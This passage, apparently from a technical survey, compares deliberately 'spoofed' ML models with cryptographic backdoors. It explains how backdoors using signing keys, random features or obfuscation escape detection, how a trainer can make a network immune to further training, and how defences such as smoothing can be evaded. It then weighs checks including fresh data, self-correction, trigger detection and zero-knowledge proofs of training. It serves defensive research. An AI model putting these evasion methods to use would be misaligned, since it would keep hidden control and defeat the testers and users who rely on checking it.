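The result doesn't apply if the secret enters another way, such as through specially chosen poisoned inputs, the random numbers used in training or the weights themselves. So it is consistent with the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Christiano and colleagues. It also assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers, and it concerns only whether the defender can reconstruct the rule. A defender who has never seen a trigger might still not notice the backdoor.

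### Spoofing and backdoors compared

The table compares strong spoofing with the three backdoors for which Goldwasser and colleagues or Kalavasis and colleagues proved undetectability:

| | Strong spoofing | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor | Backdoor in an obfuscated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of valid inputs that the trick makes wrong | Half | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |
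| Accuracy on fresh data | One half | As in the original model | As after honest training | As in the original model |
| Secret that steers the output | None | Private signing key | Vector to add to the input | Private signing key and secret string |
| Indistinguishable from | An obfuscated accurate program | The original model | An honestly trained random-feature model | An obfuscated honest model |
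| Tester's access | White-box | Black-box | White-box | White-box |
| Assumptions | iO and unique signatures | One-way functions | Hard lattice problems | iO and one-way functions |

(The secret in the last column is the one in the argument with the generator above.)

A trainer who plants a backdoor keeps control over the model after releasing it and can sell that control. A spoofed model gives its trainer no such control. Its failures occur without anyone triggering them, so the harm falls on ordinary users, whereas a backdoor may do nothing for years until somebody uses the key.

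Goldwasser and colleagues contrast their backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only on a sparse set of inputs, with the spoofed model of Moitra and colleagues, which they say is wrong on "all but a small fraction of the space". Kalavasis and colleagues similarly describe the spoofed model as wrong on every example outside the training set. Both descriptions go further than Moitra and colleagues' theorem, in which the bad model is right on half of the distribution. The contrast still holds, because half of the distribution is far more than the negligible share of inputs that a backdoor affects.

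Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that a spoofed model is an obfuscated program that doesn't resemble the product of natural training, so it would not count as undetectable by their definition. This is true of the strong construction, but it does not distinguish spoofing from backdoors in general. The backdoor that Kalavasis and colleagues later constructed is also an obfuscated program, and a tester who reads the code of the signature backdoor can see the signature check.

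Goldwasser and colleagues offer a way to neutralise some backdoors without detecting them, but say it is unclear how anyone could even attempt this with a spoofed model. A model with a backdoor still computes the right answer for almost every input, so a user who removes the trigger's effect gets a working model. But the spoofed model's answers outside its training set depend on an arbitrary cut-off number and contain no information about the correct labels, so a user cannot recover the correct labels from them.

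## Which checks expose which kind of model

A tester who receives a model usually doesn't know whether to look for spoofing or for a *sparse backdoor*, which changes the output on only a negligible share of inputs. Few checks work against both. A spoofed model makes so many mistakes that a handful of new examples reveals it. That test misses a sparse backdoor, but some methods can make such a model safe to use without finding the backdoor.

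### Fresh labelled data

The simplest check is to draw k new examples, compare the model's answers with the correct labels, and reject the model if any answer is wrong. With two labels, a spoofed model gets each new example right with probability 1/2, so the check rejects it with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. This is 99.9 per cent for k = 10 and 99.9999 per cent for k = 20.

Accurate models make mistakes too, so the tester has to tolerate a few. With 20 examples, he could reject any model that gets five or more wrong. This rule would reject a model at chance 99.4 per cent of the time, and an accurate model with a 5 per cent error rate only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

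A tester needs more data if the model fails only for one group. Suppose the drug company's model is right only half the time for 5 per cent of patients and always right for everyone else. Its error rate is then 2.5 per cent, and the tester needs 273 random patients for a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake. If he suspects the right group, ten patients from that group give the same chance.

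The same test is practically useless against a sparse backdoor. Testing with a million fresh photographs would reveal the signature backdoor with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁸.

The test works only with examples the trainer did not have, since a spoofed model can store the answers to any others. Secret labels can still leak through repeated testing. If the trainer knows the test inputs and the tester reports the exact number of mistakes each time, the trainer can change one answer per submission and work out every correct label from the changes in the score.

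Test problems can end up in a model's training data without any dishonesty. SWE-bench Verified is a public collection of programming problems that many developers have used to compare language models. In an audit released in February 2026, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A good score on those problems is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve new ones, but it is not evidence of spoofing, which would require somebody to have built the model to fail on other problems.

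### Repairing a model without finding the fault

Or Zamir has compared removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed several such methods from an older technique called program self-correction.

Their example is a program that should add and subtract modulo some number but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. If the modulus is 1,000 and the user wants 270 + 450, he picks a random number, such as 600, and asks the program for 270 + 600 and 450 − 600. The right answers are 870 and 850. He then asks for their sum, which is 720. Each of the three answers has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, so the result is right at least 55 per cent of the time. If he repeats this with other random numbers and takes the majority answer,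 an error becomes very unlikely, even though he never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the idea to models under two conditions. The model must have a low error rate ε, which the user can check on a number of fresh examples proportional to 1/ε², and the correct labels must follow a simple pattern. The user has to take only the second condition on trust, and it is an assumption about the task rather than the trainer.

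When the label is a number that depends almost linearly on the input, the user can get a reliable label for an input x by querying the model at two random points on a line through x and extrapolating from their labels to x. The user repeats this several times and takes the median. The two points depend on each other, but each has the same distribution as an ordinary input. The trainer may have corrupted the model everywhere near x, but this affects few of the points the user queries.

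The correct way to choose the points favours those far from x. Suppose the inputs fill a ball in ten dimensions and x is its centre. If the user picked a point uniformly at random along a radius, it would lie in the inner half of the radius half the time. Only one in 1,024 ordinary inputs lies that close to the centre, so a trainer could corrupt the model in this small region without raising its error rate much and still mislead the user half the time.

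This method needs fresh data only to check the error rate, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of coordinates n. However, it magnifies small errors. To guarantee a label within δ of the right one, the model must be within δ/(20n) of the right label on most inputs. With 100 coordinates, the model must be 2,000 times as precise as the label it guarantees.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a different method for models with two labels. The labels are 1 and −1, and each input has n coordinates that are also 1 or −1, with all inputs equally likely. Every labelling rule is then a weighted sum of products of coordinates. For instance, the majority of three coordinates is half of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃. The user queries the model to find out which products have large weights, then estimates those weights from fresh examples. If the model is accurate enough, the list of products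 is almost certainly the same whatever mistakes the trainer chose, so the trainer has practically no influence on the repaired model.

The proof requires that the model mislabel at most a share (τ/12)² of all inputs, where τ is the size of the smallest non-zero weight. For the majority of three coordinates, τ is 1/2 and the limit is one input in 576. A decision tree that asks at most seven questions about an input with 128 coordinates can have weights as small as 1/64, which lowers the limit to about one in 590,000.

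A spoofed model mislabels half of all inputs, so none of these guarantees apply to it. The correction method itself can fail at that error rate, not just the proof that it works. Suppose the correct label is the XOR of a fixed set of input bits. A user can find the label of x by picking a random input u and XORing the model's labels for u and for x XOR u. If the model is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, the result is right at least 80 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over 25 repetitions fails about once in 2,700 tries. But if each of the two labels is right half the time, independently of the other, the result is also right only half the time, and more repetitions don't help.

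On the task with signed inputs, the user could not make the queries, because his random inputs would have no valid signatures. These methods also require enough fresh data to check the error rate, and a user who has that data will already have caught the spoofed model.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also explain why no method can repair models for every task with much less effort than training a new one. If the correct labels have no pattern at all, the model's answer for one input gives no information about any other input. Querying even a perfectly accurate model is then hardly more useful than collecting the same number of random labelled examples, so the user might as well train a new model.

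### Averaging over noisy inputs

Smoothing is a simpler defence for models that output a number, such as a score between −1 and 1. The user runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. An input and its triggered version are close together, so their noisy copies overlap and the averages are nearly equal.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this for any model with outputs between −1 and 1. If the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, the average outputs for two inputs differ by at most about 3.84/σ times the distance between the inputs. By a standard bound, 1,060 noisy copies are enough to estimate an average to within 0.1 with 99 per cent probability, however many coordinates the input has.

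The averages also have to be accurate, which requires an assumption about the task. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over some region and the correct output changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the model's mean error, where d is the number of coordinates.

The error bound guaranteed for the smoothed model is therefore at least as large as the original model's error. If the correct outputs are close to 1 or −1 and the original model is right half the time, half of its answers are off by about 2, so its mean error is about 1. A program that always answers 0 also has a mean error of about 1, so the guarantee doesn't show that the smoothed model is any better than that program.

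The effect of smoothing on a model at chance depends on where the model's mistakes lie. If they are scattered irregularly, right and wrong answers on the noisy copies cancel out and the average is close to 0. If they fill large regions, most noisy copies get the same wrong answer as the original input, and smoothing preserves the mistake. In the strong construction, noise would invalidate the signatures, and the program would return null.

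Smoothing has weaknesses against backdoors too. The user has to know roughly how far a triggered input can be from the original. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate. A trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor with larger changes, or use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe another way around the defence, in which the trainer picks one target input and corrupts the model on everything near it, so that the noisy copies also get the wrong answer. This hardly affects overall accuracy. The method Goldwasser and colleagues give for linear rules avoids the problem because it queries the model far from the target.

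### Judging single inputs as they arrive

In the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, the defender receives a function together with one input and has to decide whether this input is a trigger. The altered function may differ from the original on at most a share ε of inputs. With unlimited computing time, the defender can proceed as follows:

1. Draw a set of random inputs and label them with the function he has received.
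2. Use these examples to predict the label of the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this with new sets of inputs and take a majority vote.
4. Reject the input if the vote disagrees with the function's own answer.

The defender needs no correct labels, because he learns from the function he distrusts. If the attacker has changed only a few inputs, most sets contain none of them, and the defender in effect learns the original function. The predictions then show what the function would have returned without the backdoor.

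In their proof, each set has about 1/(5ε) inputs, so at least four sets in five contain no altered input. Let d be the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can choose from. With enough votes, the defender's probability of failure is at most about 15dε. If d is 10 and ε is one in a million, each set has 200,000 inputs and the defender fails at most about 0.015 per cent of the time. If ε is 1 per cent, each set has only 20 inputs and the bound exceeds 1, which makes it useless. Christiano and colleagues prove that no method does much better, because the defender can approach certainty only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

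In spoofing, ε would be 1/2, and the formula would give a set size of less than one input. If the defender used larger sets anyway, half of his examples would have wrong labels. He would then learn the spoofed function, so his predictions would tend to match the model's mistakes.

A defender with limited computing time can use the same method for any efficiently learnable class of functions. But if the attacker may use arbitrary programs, the attack with punctured keys defeats the defender.

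Christiano and colleagues found a defence for decision trees that is much faster than learning. A decision tree branches on one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the label. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count how many times the tree branches on the suspicious input, and reject the input if the count is too high.

For example, suppose the original and altered trees each have at most 1,000 leaves and may differ on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of all inputs. If the trigger reaches its leaf after j questions in the original tree and k questions in the altered one, the trees disagree on every input with the same answers to all these questions. Those inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ʲ⁺ᵏ⁾ of all inputs, so j + k must be at least 60. The attacker has to use a random trigger, and the probability that a random input takes 30 or more questions in the original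 tree is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. The trigger must therefore almost always take more than 30 questions in the altered tree, and the defender can reject every input that takes 30 or more.

If the trees could differ on half of all inputs, the same argument would prove only that j + k is at least 1, and we would learn nothing from the number of questions.

### Refusing obfuscated code and training further

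A tester who refuses all obfuscated code stops the strong construction and the backdoors that rely on obfuscation. The random-feature backdoor and the weak construction's plain table still pass.

Someone who receives a model could also train it further to try to destroy whatever the original trainer has hidden. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that the original trainer can prevent this. For any network of threshold neurons, which output only 0 or 1, they construct another that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method.

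The new network contains three copies of the old one and a final neuron that returns the majority of their answers, so it has one more layer and about three times as many neurons. Gradient descent calculates how the output would change if each weight changed slightly on its own. Changing one weight in a copy can affect only that copy's answer, so the majority stays the same. Small changes to the final neuron don't affect the output either, because its three inputs are always all 0 or all 1, and any threshold between 0 and 3 would give the same result as the 1.5 it uses. Every calculated change is therefore zero, and the weights stay the same whatever data the tester uses.

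Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues were writing about backdoors, but the construction works for any such network, including one converted from a spoofed program. The tester would notice that training has no effect and could reject the model for that reason.

Further training can help if the trainer has taken no precaution against it. Liu and colleagues deliberately made a bad ResNet18, and further training with the usual techniques against overfitting repaired it. But their model was an ordinary network, and there is no reason to expect the same of an obfuscated program. A tester who has only the original training set also has little to correct, because a spoofed model already gets every example in it right.

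### Proofs of training

A stricter approach is to agree on the training algorithm in advance and require proof that the trainer used it. The trainer first publishes a *commitment* to the data, a short string that reveals nothing about them but prevents the trainer from changing them later. After training, the trainer supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that running the algorithm on these data produced the released model and reveals nothing else about the data. But as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes, the proof doesn't hide the training method, which the tester has to know to check it. A company that wants to keep its method secret therefore can't use this approach.

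A proof that an agreed training algorithm produced the model excludes spoofing by obfuscation, because such an algorithm would not produce an obfuscated lookup table. But if the data have random labels, the algorithm may memorise them, and the proof will still be valid. The tester therefore also needs a reason to believe that the algorithm generalises from data of this kind.

The main obstacle is the time and computation that proofs require. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it runs for a long time, often uses random numbers and is orders of magnitude more complex. Most of the early work dealt with logistic regression and decision trees. *ZKBoost* (2026) concerns XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For neural networks, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen, which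 needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an eleven-layer image network. At this rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days to prove. The paper also cites proofs of privacy-preserving training that took around 100 hours for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and describes proving every training step of a large language model as impractical with current techniques.

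What these systems prove differs from what a computer does during training. Existing proof systems for real-valued data verify a rounded version of the computation and don't directly show how close the result is to the exact one. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and constructs a proof in which the prover and the tester both calculate approximately. The tester always accepts a result close enough to the exact one and, with high probability, rejects one that is too far off.

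This is difficult because each check must allow for a small rounding error, which a dishonest trainer could exploit at every step. Das and colleagues choose the allowances backwards from the input, so that a large error in the final result almost always violates at least one of them. Their method is theoretical, and the work it requires grows with the number of calculations that must be done in sequence. Training has very many of these because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

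Random numbers are a further weakness, because a proof that doesn't cover them will not stop the random-feature backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues list three remedies:

- The tester supplies the random numbers himself.
- The trainer proves that it drew them correctly.
- Several servers generate them together by a coin-flipping protocol. In a simple version, each server commits to a random string, all of them reveal their strings, and the XOR of the strings is the result. It is random as long as at least one server is honest and all of them reveal what they committed to.

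The same loophole could let through the ResNet18 that generalises badly. Networks usually start training from random weights, but this one started from weights already trained to fit random labels, so a proof that accepted any starting weights would accept it.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues see a more serious limitation of proofs of training, which remains even if the random numbers are trustworthy. The proofs suit a client who knows which algorithm to run and lacks only the computers. If the client also relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the method, there is no agreed algorithm to check.

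### Proofs of accuracy

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the cost by proving how well the finished model performs, not how the trainer produced it. Despite its name, zkLLMPoT is therefore not a proof of training. It allows a trainer to keep its model secret and still take a test on fresh data:

1. The tester decides how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
2. The trainer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
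3. Only then does the tester choose the test texts and send them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights produce the claimed score.

The trainer commits to the model before the test, so they can't adapt it to the test. But if the tester takes the texts from a public source, those texts may have been in the model's training data.

The computation required does not depend on how long training took. In benchmarks of the main operations in a language model, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second for texts of 512 tokens. The proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights, so a tester who will use the original model has to assume that rounding makes little difference.

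This test exposes a spoofed model but misses a sparse backdoor, for the same reasons as any other test on fresh data.

A tester may also want to know whether a model is nearly as good as the best one of its kind, which is harder to establish than its error rate. Without help, he might have to collect enough data to train a good model himself. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, showed that for some kinds of model, he can instead question an untrusted trainer and check the answers with far fewer labelled examples than learning would take. Checking other kinds takes almost as many examples as learning. He always needs some labelled examples from a source he trusts, so the method does not help a tester who has only the published training set.

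### The checks compared

In the table, "proved" means that the verdict follows from simple arithmetic or is a theorem in one of the works above, in some cases under cryptographic assumptions. "Inferred" means that the verdict follows from comparing the assumptions of these works, though none of the works proves it directly.

| Check | What it requires | Against a spoofed model | Against a sparse backdoor |
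|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labelled data | Examples the trainer did not know | Exposes it (proved) | Misses it (proved) |
| Repair by querying the model | A model that is right almost everywhere, and labels with a simple pattern | No guarantee (inferred) | Neutralises it (proved) |
| Smoothing | Correct outputs that vary gradually, and a known limit on the size of the trigger | No useful guarantee (inferred) | Neutralises small triggers (proved), but not larger ones |
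| Judging single inputs | Very few altered inputs, and a class of models that is easy to learn | No guarantee (inferred) | Recognises triggers in such classes, but not in arbitrary programs (both proved) |
| Refusing obfuscated code | A way to recognise it | Rejects the strong construction, accepts the weak one (inferred) | Rejects obfuscated backdoors, accepts the random-feature one (inferred) |
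| Further training | Weights that respond to training | Trainer can make it ineffective (inferred) | Trainer can make it ineffective (proved) |
| Proof of training, random numbers unchecked | Committed data, and an agreed algorithm that generalises | Rejects obfuscated programs, may accept networks with bad starting weights (inferred) | Misses the random-feature backdoor (proved) |
| Proof of training, random numbers checked | The same, and trustworthy random numbers | Rejects it (inferred) | Rejects it unless it entered through the data (inferred) |
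| Proof of accuracy | Examples the trainer did not know | Exposes it (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) |
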